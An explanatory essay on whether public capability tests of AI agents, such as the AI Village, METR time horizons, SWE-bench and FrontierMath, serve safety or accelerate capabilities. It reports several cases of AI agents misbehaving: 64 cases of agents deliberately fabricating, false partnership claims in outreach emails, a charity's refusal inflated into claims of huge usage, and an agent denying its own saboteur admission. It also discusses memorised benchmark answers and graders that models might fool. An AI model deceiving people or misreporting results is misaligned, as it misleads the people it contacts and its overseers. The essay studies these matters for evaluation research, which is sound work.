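# Public capability tests of AI agents: safety research or a spur to capabilities?

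## What is being tested, and what the dispute is about

In a public capability test of an AI agent, an organisation gives an AI system a job to do on a computer and publishes how far it got. Many of the groups that run or fund these tests want to reduce the risks from AI. They argue that governments and the public cannot respond to abilities they don't know about. Some critics, often worried about the same risks, think the tests help developers build stronger agents sooner. Some also object that the work is often called "alignment research", which ordinarily means research on getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend for them.

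### Terms

A language model takes in text and images and puts out text. It becomes an *agent* when software around it lets it take many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account. In a 2023 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work now called Coefficient Giving, described an agent as a language model plus a program that carries out the actions the model picks, reports the results back to it and keeps the history. That program is the *scaffold*. A chatbot can draft a short Python script, but the same model in a scaffold can also run the script, read the error message, fix the bug and run it again.

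A *capability evaluation* tests what a system can do when it tries. In an early example that Open Philanthropy cites, an agent running on GPT-4 tried to phish a volunteer. It researched the volunteer online and wrote a reasonable email, but the accompanying web page it made looked unconvincing.

A *propensity evaluation* tests what a system tends to do, for example whether it deceives people or oversteps its instructions. One example comes from the AI Village, a public trial in which a group of agents has worked on one goal after another since April 2025. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that the Village team searched 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning for signs of deliberate deception and found 64 cases in which an agent stated an intention to make something up and then did so. The same run can serve both capability and propensity evaluations, depending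 on what the evaluators look for in the logs.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare systems. WebArena, for instance, gives agents errands on websites and checks whether they completed them. An *open-ended real-world task*, such as raising money for a charity or publishing a phone app, has no fixed solution, and the agent pursues it with real tools among real people. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) reports a trial in which an agent had to publish an app. The agent had to sign the app, release a privacy policy, fill in Apple's forms and get the app through review, and the app is now in the App Store.

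### The AI Village

Sage, the small organisation behind the website AI Digest, started the Village on 1 April 2025 with four agents. Each had its own computer with internet access, and all four shared a group chat. The founders gave them the long-term goal of choosing a charity and raising as much money for it as possible. The agents ran for two hours every weekday. Anyone could watch and, at first, write to the agents in the chat.

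Each agent runs in a simple loop, which the AI Village team describes in its FAQ. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with its situation, its tools, its own notes and the latest events. The model replies with one action, such as a click at certain coordinates or a message to the group. The server performs the action, takes a screenshot and sends a new prompt. About every 40 actions, the scaffold prompts the agent to choose what to keep in its notes, because the next session begins with only those notes. The agent's memory carries over from one goal to the next through these notes, which it has to shorten when they grow too long.

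The scaffold is deliberately general. Models play Pokémon far better in scaffolds written specially for it, with tools that read the state of the game, but it's then hard to tell how much of their success is due to the programmer. To check that the general scaffold wasn't holding the agents back, the team ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Over four months, the team noticed no major difference between the two. The comparison was informal and covered only one model, but the result is reassuring.

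Humans rarely step in. In a week of about 20 running hours, the team posts the goal and then perhaps one to four steering messages, usually because something in the scaffold has broken, the agents have reasonably misunderstood their environment, or they have drifted very far from the goal. The one large exception is that agents must now request approval before they contact strangers or post on sites meant for people, and a human decides each request. A fundraiser in today's Village therefore runs under a restriction that a less scrupulous operator wouldn't impose.

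Between April and December 2025, by Tekofsky's count, 19 models worked on 16 goals. They raised about $2,000 for charity, most of it through Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then wrote a piece of interactive fiction and gathered 23 people in Dolores Park in San Francisco to hear it. Humans were active in the chat during both projects. The team closed the chat partway through the next goal, a contest to sell merchandise that made about $200. According to the FAQ, viewers wrote in the chat until August, so the project's accounts differ by a couple of months on when the agents began to work alone. After the chat closed, the agents recruited 39 participants for an experiment they had designed without a control condition, and a Substack newsletter by Claude Opus 4.5 gained 98 subscribers in a week.

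It's hard to tell how much of this was due to the agents' skill. Tekofsky acknowledges that Village viewers were often the agents' audience and customers. A commenter under *My pitch for the AI Village*, a 2025 essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, complained that people from AI safety circles sometimes acted as the agents' facilitators. To the commenter, the interesting question was whether an agent could win over outsiders.

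The failures are at least as informative. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, the other agents accepted that it existed, and the group lost more than eight hours to it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept mistaking its own misclicks for system bugs and published a plea for help from a "trapped AI". In a chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, to choose their moves. Claude agents tried to send around 300 emails to charities and game sites, most containing false claims about partnerships or users. Only dozens arrived, because the agents had also made up many of the addresses.

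In *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, Kozobarich traced one of those false claims through the agents' notes. The agents had offered the charity Heifer International a tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and Heifer had sent a polite and probably automated refusal. The agents recorded the reply as evidence of interest. By the end of the campaign, they were telling other organisations that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

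Later models did better. Tekofsky reports that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches and built 18 exhibits for an online museum, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet managed 8 of each. By 2026, according to Kozobarich, the Village had grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day. The FAQ gives the number of agents only as "over 15" and lists computing and infrastructure costs of around $10,000 a month. Most of the problems Kozobarich describes involve groups of agents. During a game with secret saboteurs, one agent admitted in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied having said so, and the others began to doubt their own logs. The team has since offered more than a year of transcripts to outside researchers.

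### A scored alternative

METR, a nonprofit whose name stands for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, measures agents in a very different way. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR collects tasks with a clear scoring rule, most of them in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person, mainly by timing people at work on them. It runs an agent on the tasks repeatedly and fits a curve for the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a human the time *t*:

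p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon, the task length *t* at which *p* is one half. If β is 1 and the horizon is one hour, the model succeeds on a quarter of three-hour tasks and 80% of 15-minute tasks. Task length here is the time a human needs, and the agent may finish a one-hour task in five minutes.

The result is one number per model, which anyone can plot against the release date. This requires every task to have a clear score and an environment that METR can reset and run again, and much ordinary work has neither. In the Village, agents have to decide what the job is, and they depend on people who may not reply. But the Village runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, and strong agents can lose days to the mistakes of weak ones. Tekofsky calls the Village's results existence proofs, meaning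 they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often it would happen again. Kozobarich compares the Village to a field site.

Kokotajlo calls the Village a "qualitative benchmark". He had in mind the rows of pictures that successive versions of the image generator Midjourney produce from a single prompt, which convey progress better than any score. The phrase is slightly odd, because a benchmark in the strict sense has fixed tasks and a scoring rule, and the Village has neither. This matters for the dispute because a developer can't easily train a model against a test that nobody can repeat.

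### How the dispute arose

The argument is older than the Village. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano had founded. In a talk, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*, Beth Barnes, who led the team, argued that evaluations could reduce existential risk from AI. In 2023, Christiano discussed whether to publish what such tests find in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He was ambivalent about improving the design of agents and said he would hesitate to deliberately speed up their development for the sake of safety. He was much less worried about sharing information on what agents can do.

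That November Open Philanthropy offered funding for agent benchmarks (Cotra 2023, *Two New Requests for Proposals*). Before announcing the call, Cotra asked senior people in the field whether it would do net harm, and *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs to study LLM capabilities* gives their answers. The funder wanted tests hard enough that high scores would make a sceptic more open to the idea that agents could soon automate important professions, and low scores would reassure a worried expert for a while. It argued that existing benchmarks couldn't do this because most of them consisted of self-contained questions, games or small web errands, and people with different starting views drew different conclusions from the same scores. It cited Mustafa Suleyman's proposal that an AI system should try to make a million dollars as an example of a suitably consequential task.

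The funder offered $0.3 million to $3 million per project and had paid out $25 million by the time the funding call closed in July 2024. It conceded in the call that such benchmarks might accelerate dangerous AI, but judged that the benefits outweighed this risk.

A forum post, *Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants*, questioned a grant of $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University for a benchmark of office and software work. Graham Neubig, the professor in charge, was also a co-founder of All Hands AI, a company that builds an open-source software agent. His two roles show how close the people who measure agents can be to the people who build them, though they don't show that the grant sped up capabilities. In February 2025 the funder opened a second call, this time asking for benchmarks of abilities relevant to global catastrophes, along with work on the science of evaluation and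 on access for outside testers.

Kokotajlo published his pitch in mid-2025, when the Village was still running four agents for two hours a day. He pledged $100,000, which he estimated was enough to bring it to about eight hours, and made what he called a wild guess that AI safety funders should be giving it $4 million a year. He disclosed that the Village was largely his idea. He argued that researchers would learn things from the Village that benchmarks miss, and that its stories would spread and show the public what agents are like. He also raised the main worry, that researchers at AI companies would learn their models' weaknesses and fix them. He replied that the same objection would count against METR, whose work he thought was probably good.

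Commenters raised three objections. One thought that capability evaluations probably do net harm unless evaluators work to stop developers from using them as optimisation targets. Gabriel Alfour, an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, objected that AI already had plenty of hype and that a project which added to it shouldn't get 4% of alignment spending. A third commenter, who cited ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark that helped to set off the deep-learning boom, wanted people to stop presenting capability evaluations as alignment work.

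### Two questions in one

The comment about ImageNet shifts within a few lines from the effects of capability evaluations to what they can fairly be called. Alfour's comment also mixes these questions, because he complains both that the Village pushes capabilities and that it isn't work on the core problems. Kokotajlo's comparison with METR has a similar weakness. If METR does good, that is some reason to think the Village does too, but it isn't evidence of what kind of research either one does.

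Whether a test does more good than harm depends on who reads the results, what they do next, and what would have happened without the test. What kind of research it is is a separate question, which depends on what the researchers are trying to find out. Open Philanthropy kept the two questions apart in its 2023 call for proposals. It believed that agent benchmarks would do more good than harm, but it made projects that measure models' alignment, values or ethics ineligible for the same money, so by its own terms it was not funding alignment research.

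Research can also be safety research and still do more harm than good. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers concerned with alignment did much of the early work on it, as a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write down, and OpenAI later used it to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Many people in the field would dispute that the investment that followed did more to hasten dangerous systems than the method did to make them safe. Even if it did, the method would still have been alignment research.

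## How a published test can become a training target

Developers improve what they can measure, so a good public test of agents is useful to them too. In *Could someone who thinks capabilities benchmarks are safety work explain the basic idea to me?*, a forum commenter wondered who such tests were meant to benefit. The commenter thought they might help legislators, but could much more easily see their value to someone who is building an AI to do machine-learning research and wants to know where it falls short.

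A published test can lead to a stronger model in four steps. First, an evaluator publishes the tasks and the scoring rule. A developer then runs the tasks on its own models, which it can do cheaply and often if a program does the scoring. It starts using the scores to decide things such as which version of a model to keep and which kinds of training data to buy. Finally, it trains models on the tasks or on close copies.

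Two co-founders of OpenAI describe the later steps as routine. Ilya Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (2025) that, from what he hears, every company has teams that produce new reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks in which a model learns by trial and reward. He thinks these teams "take inspiration from the evals", often without quite meaning to, because they want the scores to look good on release day. Andrej Karpathy makes a stronger claim in his *2025 LLM Year in Review*. Because benchmarks and training environments both need answers that a program can check, he thinks teams inevitably build environments that closely resemble the benchmarks. Both men know the industry, but neither names a model or a test, and their accounts leave open how much of any particular model's progress came from this practice.

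### From a scored task to a reward

For a newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use training environments. In one of their examples, an agent gets a copy of Excel, a raw dataset and an instruction to make a pivot table of revenue by region. A grading program then compares the table with a reference solution. A benchmark records the result as a pass or a fail, while a developer training a model runs it on the same task many times and uses the results to adjust the model.

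Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two of them match the reference. Each success earns a reward of 1 and each failure 0, so the average reward is 0.25. A common family of training methods compares each attempt with that average:

A = r − r̄

Here *r* is the reward for one attempt and *r̄* is the average over all eight. The two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25. (Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards.) The training program then adjusts the model's weights to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely. If all eight attempts fail, or all eight succeed, every *A* is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

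Difficulty therefore matters a great deal to trainers. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one said a developer might drop a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. They also wanted tasks to range smoothly from easy to hard. Above all, they wanted a grader that the model can't fool, because otherwise training would reward the model for fooling it.

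Funders of benchmarks have a similar list. In *Two new RFPs on the real-world impacts of LLMs*, a set of slides about its 2023 funding calls, Open Philanthropy asked for tests that are cheap to run, give consistent scores, have objective grading and rise gradually in difficulty, with partial credit if necessary. A task set with all these properties already has most of what a training environment needs. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought the people best at making training tasks are probably those who have made benchmarks that others use.

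Some office tests are harder to turn into training targets. GDPval, an OpenAI test with more than 1,000 tasks from 44 occupations, relies on human experts to choose between the model's work and a professional's. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes tasks such as preparing a tax return for a fictitious person or making slides for a resort. A developer can't easily pay an expert to judge each of many thousands of training attempts. It can pay experts once to write a marking guide and have another language model apply it, though the reward is then only as good as the guide. Data firms such as Mercor already write such guides in large numbers.

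### What developers already buy

Developers get most of their training tasks from their own staff and from a new industry that sells them. Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that make environments. Some hire programmers to copy websites such as DoorDash, at about $20,000 per site, and Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack. Single tasks mostly cost $200 to $2,000. A developer pays four or five times the ordinary price for exclusive use of an environment. An employee at one of the startups estimated that customers request environments for training 10 to 20 times as often as for benchmarking.

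How much the developers spend in total is uncertain. According to Barber and Denain, The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic actually spends tens of millions of dollars a year with coding and computer-use vendors, and projects that this will grow three- to fivefold into 2026. Even fivefold growth would leave that spending well short of $1 billion, but the $1 billion figure is for spending Anthropic had discussed, not money it had spent. Investors, at least, expect the market to grow. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reports that Fleet, a two-year-old seller of environments, has reached a valuation of $750 million.

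At $200 to $2,000 each, 500 training tasks would cost a developer roughly $100,000 to $1 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. By comparison, an evaluator who publishes 500 good tasks saves a large developer very little money.

A published method for creating tasks can be more useful than the tasks themselves. SWE-rebench, a coding benchmark, shows how to turn public software projects into tasks automatically. As Kourabi and Patel describe it, the pipeline starts with 450,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). It keeps those that fix a described problem and come with tests, uses a language model to work out how to install each program, and runs the tests. At least one test must fail before the fix and pass after it, and the fix must not break anything that worked before. This leaves 21,336 tasks.

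The same method works for training. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub, the site where most open-source programmers keep their code. Kourabi and Patel infer that other developers probably run similar pipelines. According to Barber and Denain, Prime Intellect, which hosts an open collection of environments, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks, a public example of tests being turned into training environments.

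### The ImageNet comparison

The commenter on *My pitch for the AI Village* who brought up ImageNet thought that benchmark "got everything going" in modern AI. ImageNet is the best-known case of a test that sped up a field, but its creators also supplied about 1.2 million labelled training images in 1,000 categories and ran a yearly contest from 2010. All entries were scored on the same measure, the share of test images for which the correct label was missing from a program's five best guesses. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton got an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and within a few years most of the field had switched to neural networks.

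Agent benchmarks usually supply a common score, and often a leaderboard that works as a permanent contest, but they rarely supply much training data. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark with the fullest record, has 500 tasks, whereas the 2012 network learned from over a million examples.

Reinforcement learning weakens this defence. The model produces its own attempts and an automatic grader marks them, which gives the agent roughly what the labels gave the image programs. A few thousand tasks with a reliable grader can therefore generate a very large amount of labelled experience.

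The Village has no such grader. Its team does offer transcripts to researchers, and a developer could train a model to imitate the good runs. But the runs come from the developers' own models, and in many of them the agents get lost. So the ImageNet argument, though strong against a benchmark that anyone can download and score, is rather weak against the Village.

The argument also rests on one famous success. Measuring how benchmarks steer research would require comparing fields or periods with and without them, and counting the forgotten benchmarks too. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* that when one rule decides which ideas survive, ideas that don't fit it are lost, even if they would have been useful for something else. They don't measure this effect. If they are right, benchmarks speed up some lines of work by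 drawing effort away from others. They think this does the most harm when the field wants AI that is aligned, interpretable and safe as well as capable.

### Whether a developer can repeat the test

Another commenter on Kokotajlo's pitch, the one who thought capability evaluations were harmful by default, said that any exception would require at least that AI companies never have direct access to the evaluation. Kokotajlo asked whether he should be suppressing information about what AIs can do. The commenter replied that sharing such information seemed good in itself, but that the way of getting it becomes a problem when it also gives companies an easy feedback loop. They worried most about "easy-repeatability". They weren't sure how far the Village had this problem, but suspected that the much bigger future versions Kokotajlo had imagined would have it.

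A developer who reads that the Village's agents emailed invented addresses learns one fact about its model. If the developer can also run that email task a thousand times overnight, it can find out whether each attempted fix worked.

Publishing a test is "harmful by default" only if gains on the test also carry over to real work, the resulting speed-up is bad, and the public learns too little to make up for it. Withholding access to the test isn't complete protection, since a developer can build its own version from a published description.

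Designs differ a lot in how easily a developer can repeat them. This table runs from the easiest to the hardest.

| Design | How often a developer can run it | What the developer gets back | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public benchmark with automatic scoring | As often as it can pay for computing | A score and every detail of each failure | SWE-bench Verified |
| Test that the developer can query | As often as the evaluator's limits allow | A score, sometimes one for each task | The ImageNet contest's test server |
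| Private task set | Only when the evaluator agrees to test a model | Whatever the evaluator reports | A set of tasks that never leaves the evaluator |
| One-off live run | Never in quite the same form | A record of what happened | The AI Village |

A test that developers can submit to repeatedly leaks information even if they never see the tasks. Suppose a developer submits 20 versions of a model to a test of 100 tasks, and each version would succeed half the time in the long run. Chance alone moves each score by about 5 points either way, so the best of the 20 will score about 59% on average, although it's no better than the rest. This is why organisers limit submissions. In 2015 the ImageNet organisers found that a team at Baidu, the Chinese technology company, had used extra accounts to get around the limit of two submissions a week, and barred the team from the contest for a year.

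A live run is much harder to practise on. Sixty-four attempts at a single 20-hour Village week would take 1,280 hours, and in each one the agents would have to approach real charities and customers. Someone would then have to decide which attempts went well. One commenter on Kokotajlo's pitch worried that the Village underestimates the agents, partly because developers haven't trained them to use its scaffold.

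Simulation makes an open-ended task much more repeatable. Andon Labs, which tests agents by letting them run small businesses, also makes Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine and is scored on the money it ends up with. Any developer could restart a simulation like that as often as it likes. Google and xAI have reported Vending-Bench results when launching models, but those results aren't evidence that they trained on it.

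Companies that sell training environments are also moving toward long tasks across several programs. Kourabi and Patel describe copies of Gmail, Slack and Salesforce that a developer can combine into longer jobs, and one founder told Barber and Denain that such tasks are the future of the business. A published account of a live run could give these companies ideas for what to simulate.

### What happened to SWE-bench

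SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-documented public case of developers working to raise their scores on a benchmark. Each problem comes from a bug report or feature request in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report or request, along with the code from before the change was made, and has to write a change that passes hidden tests.

OpenAI found many faulty problems in the original SWE-bench set. It had three software engineers review each of 1,699 of the problems, and in August 2024 it published the 500 best as SWE-benchVerified. OpenAI made the test partly for safety purposes, because its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, includes tracking models' software engineering ability. The test also became one of the industry's main benchmarks, and developers routinely reported their scores on it when announcing new models.

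Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose quickly. In early 2025, the best models could solve about 40% to 52% of the problems. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the record rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before 23 February 2026, when the company explained why it had stopped reporting the score.

OpenAI had audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4%, or about 82 problems. In one, the hidden tests call a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole test. A model that solved every sound problem and no faulty one would therefore score around 84%, and the record was already close to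 that.

Some of the recorded results came from memorization. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a feature from a later release of the software. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over up to 15 turns per task. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number.

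This contamination could have been accidental, since developers train on public code, which included the fixes. Memorising answers doesn't make a model a better programmer. To the extent that memorisation explains the scores, the benchmark misled people about progress and did little to speed it up.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, a test by the data company Scale AI with longer tasks from both public and private code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that the company now considers about 30% of the tasks broken. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that OpenAI retracted its recommendation on 8 July 2026, the same week as the release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

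The best model scored 80% on a test in which 30% of the tasks are broken, so broken tasks that it passed make up at least a tenth of the test. Some of these tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. OpenAI competes here as well as being the auditor, so it has an interest in which tests count. But Epoch AI also finds fault with the older test, rating it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

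Groups that worry about AI risk have also helped to keep these tests running. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, runs SWE-bench Pro for its public dashboard. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes how CAIS fixed problems in the open software that runs the test and released its own version of the dataset for that software. This work makes the test easier for anyone to run, including AI developers. It probably helps small developers more, because large ones have their own infrastructure.

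### Whether the gains carried over

The critics' case depends on gains on the test carrying over to real work. If a model only learns to pass the test, the developer has wasted time and the score misleads everyone else, but powerful AI is no closer.

The best direct evidence comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). METR asked four people who maintain three of the SWE-bench projects to review 296 changes by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The reviewers didn't know whether a human or an AI had written a change. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model scores 50% if the reviewers accept 34% of its changes.

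Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests. The models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader. Some changes didn't solve the problem or broke other code, and many were simply written in a way the project wouldn't want. METR warns that each model had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments as a human programmer would, and that better prompting might fix many of the faults.

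The progress may still be real despite a gap of this size. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, the maintainers' acceptance rate hardly moved, but many code changes went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, the improvement was mostly in code quality, which the automatic tests don't measure. Developers must have had other reasons to improve it, such as satisfying paying customers.

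The tested skill may have improved faster than the untested one. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year less than the automatic ones, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR counts only models that held the record when they came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. METR calls this weak evidence, which seems right.

Sutskever thinks something like this is happening more widely. He compares current models to a student who practises 10,000 hours for programming contests and becomes brilliant at them, but whom you wouldn't expect to do best in a later career. The interviews with environment builders are more mixed. One founder found that maths tasks transfer poorly to other abilities, while Barber and Denain report that training on code has already brought demonstrated gains.

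Epoch AI separately analyzed work that programmers had accepted. It had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would need to reproduce each of 7,524 changes made to OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of working days, one contributor produced work estimated to take that engineer more than 24 hours. AI estimates of human effort may well be wrong, and people who build a coding agent are presumably better than most at using one. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the models only learned to pass tests.

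So real coding ability rose, but by less than the scores suggest. It is harder to establish whether the benchmark caused any of the rise, because developers were also spending more on training in those years and coding tools had become a large business. Kourabi and Patel attribute 18 months of OpenAI's progress, up to GPT-5, to more reinforcement learning on top of a single underlying model. Some of that training may have used tasks in the style of SWE-bench, but OpenAI had strong reasons to train on code whether or not SWE-bench existed. A developer could provide better evidence by training two otherwise identical models, one with tasks modelled on the benchmark and one without. Outside researchers can come closest to this by checking whether abilities that a benchmark covers improve faster than similar ones that no popular benchmark covers. METR's comparison of speeds is close to such a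 check, but its result is very shaky.

### Keeping tasks out of training

Evaluators can make their tests harder to train on, most obviously by withholding tasks. The Open Philanthropy slides mention this as a remedy for some benchmarks. A common compromise is to publish some tasks as examples and keep the rest secret. If a model does much better on the published tasks than on secret ones of the same difficulty, its developer has probably trained it on the published tasks in some form.

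Secrecy makes a test harder to check. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Pro because it could read the tasks, and it still needed five engineers for each suspect task. A private test with as many faults might keep producing headline scores for a long time. Sceptics also have less reason to trust scores on tasks that nobody outside can see, and these benchmarks were meant partly to persuade sceptics. Writing tasks privately is also expensive. The experts behind GDPval averaged 14 years of experience, and OpenAI describes the approach as resource-intensive.

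Marker strings take much less effort. An evaluator puts a long random string, often called a canary, into every file of a test, and a developer that finds the string in its training data removes the document. OpenAI recommends that developers filter strictly for these strings and that evaluators put passwords on their datasets. But a marker works only if the developer looks for it, and only on copies that still contain it. It would have done little for SWE-bench, because the fixes were on GitHub before the test was made. A marker also doesn't stop a developer from writing new tasks of the same kind to train on.

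A semi-private test set stays off the public web, but the evaluator sends its tasks to models that run on the developers' servers, so the developers could in principle keep copies. The evaluator can limit the number of runs, replace the tasks regularly, or ask developers to promise not to store them. A promise costs little but is hard to verify. Replacing the tasks gives better protection, but each new set costs money and makes scores from different years harder to compare.

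FrontierMath shows what can go wrong when a test relies on a developer's promise not to train on it. Epoch AI commissioned hundreds of very hard maths problems from mathematicians, with answers that a program can check, and announced the test in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Epoch disclosed only afterwards that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, apart from a held-out set, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch conceded that it should have been more open.

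OpenAI could have kept that agreement to the letter and still benefited. A developer that has the problems can use scores on them to choose between versions of a model, or notice that the model is weak in some branch of maths and buy more training problems in that branch. OpenAI's access doesn't show that it did either, and outsiders have no good way to find out.

Epoch could at least run the models itself. OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini with a Python tool, while Epoch's own evaluation gave 11%. The gap is a good reason to prefer the evaluator's number, though it isn't evidence of cheating, because the setups differed. A rule that developers never get access to the test would have prevented the arrangement, and Epoch would have needed another funder for several hundred problems that few people can write.

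## How measuring an agent well can mean building a better one

An evaluator that keeps its tasks secret can still help developers, because it usually has to build an agent to attempt them. If the scaffold is poor, the agent fails, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability. Researchers use *elicitation* to mean getting a model to perform as well as it can, through better prompts, better scaffolds or extra training.

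A mistake here matters most when a developer relies on a low score to go without safeguards. The developer may later improve the software around the model, or thieves may steal the model's weights and work on it harder than the evaluator did. METR (2024) therefore recommends a safety margin. Let *s* be the measured score, *m* the margin and *T* the score at which safeguards become necessary. The model passes only if

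s + m < T

Suppose the threshold *T* is 40% and the agent scores 35%. The agent passes if the evaluator ignores later improvements, but fails if the evaluator allows 8 points for better elicitation. To choose the margin *m* sensibly, someone has to find out how much better elicitation adds, which they can only do by improving some agents.

### What an evaluator adds to a model

A scaffold can be very small. In 2025 the SWE-bench team published the full code of mini-SWE-agent, whose core is about 100 lines of Python. The model writes one shell command, and the program runs it and sends back the output. This repeats until the model submits its work or reaches 250 steps or a cost of $3. If the output is 10,000 characters or more, the program keeps only the first and last 5,000. The prompt includes a suggested order of work: find the relevant files, reproduce the bug, fix it, run the program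 again and test unusual cases.

Evaluators can add to this by giving the agent a file editor, a web browser and a way to read images. They can manage its memory by shortening the record of what it has done, or by starting a fresh copy of the model with a summary from the last one. They can also divide the work among copies of the model. Claude Code can start extra copies to search through code or plan the next steps. In METR's Triframe scaffold, one copy advises on strategy before every action, several others propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action.

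Retries can help even more. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. But this only helps if something can pick out the successful try. If the scaffold picks one of the five at random, the success rate stays at 30%.

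In METR's 2024 experiments, its strongest agent generated eight possible actions at every step, and a second model chose among them. METR had trained that second model on 8,947 human ratings of actions. A company that wanted to sell an agent might well do the same.

### The dilemma

In a 2025 forum thread about METR and the AI Village, Gabriel Alfour argued that evaluators have a problem whether their scaffolds are weak or strong. With weak scaffolds, they miss what models can do and make people too confident that things are fine, while with strong ones they are doing "public competitive elicitation", work that AI companies would otherwise have to do themselves. He cited Claude Code and Cursor, commercial coding agents whose advantage he thought came mainly from scaffolding.

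Both of Alfour's worries are serious if a better scaffold doubles what the agent can do. If it adds only two percentage points to the agent's score, an evaluator using a plain scaffold misses little of the agent's ability, and publishing a better one does little to advance capabilities.

Another participant doubted that scaffolds add much, noting that Claude Opus 4 scored 67% on SWE-bench with only a shell and 74% with a fuller scaffold. The participant added that METR's attempts to improve its agents had gained less than it would have by waiting six months for developers to train better models.

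The first claim is roughly right. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) reports two *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard entries for Claude 4 Opus alone, with a median of 70.4% and a best score of 73.2%. The lower score must therefore be 67.6%, which fits the score quoted for the minimal agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude 4* gives 72.5%. The gap is about five or six points, a little less than the participant said.

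However, the gap is weak evidence of what an elaborate commercial scaffold adds, because both scaffolds were simple. Anthropic's scaffold for the 72.5% score had only two tools, a shell and a file editor, according to BestHub's *Claude 4 and Claude Code Released*. Extra attempts made a bigger difference. Beebom's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 Set a New Benchmark* reports that the score rose to 79.4%, about 12 points above the minimal agent's, when Anthropic ran several attempts in parallel.

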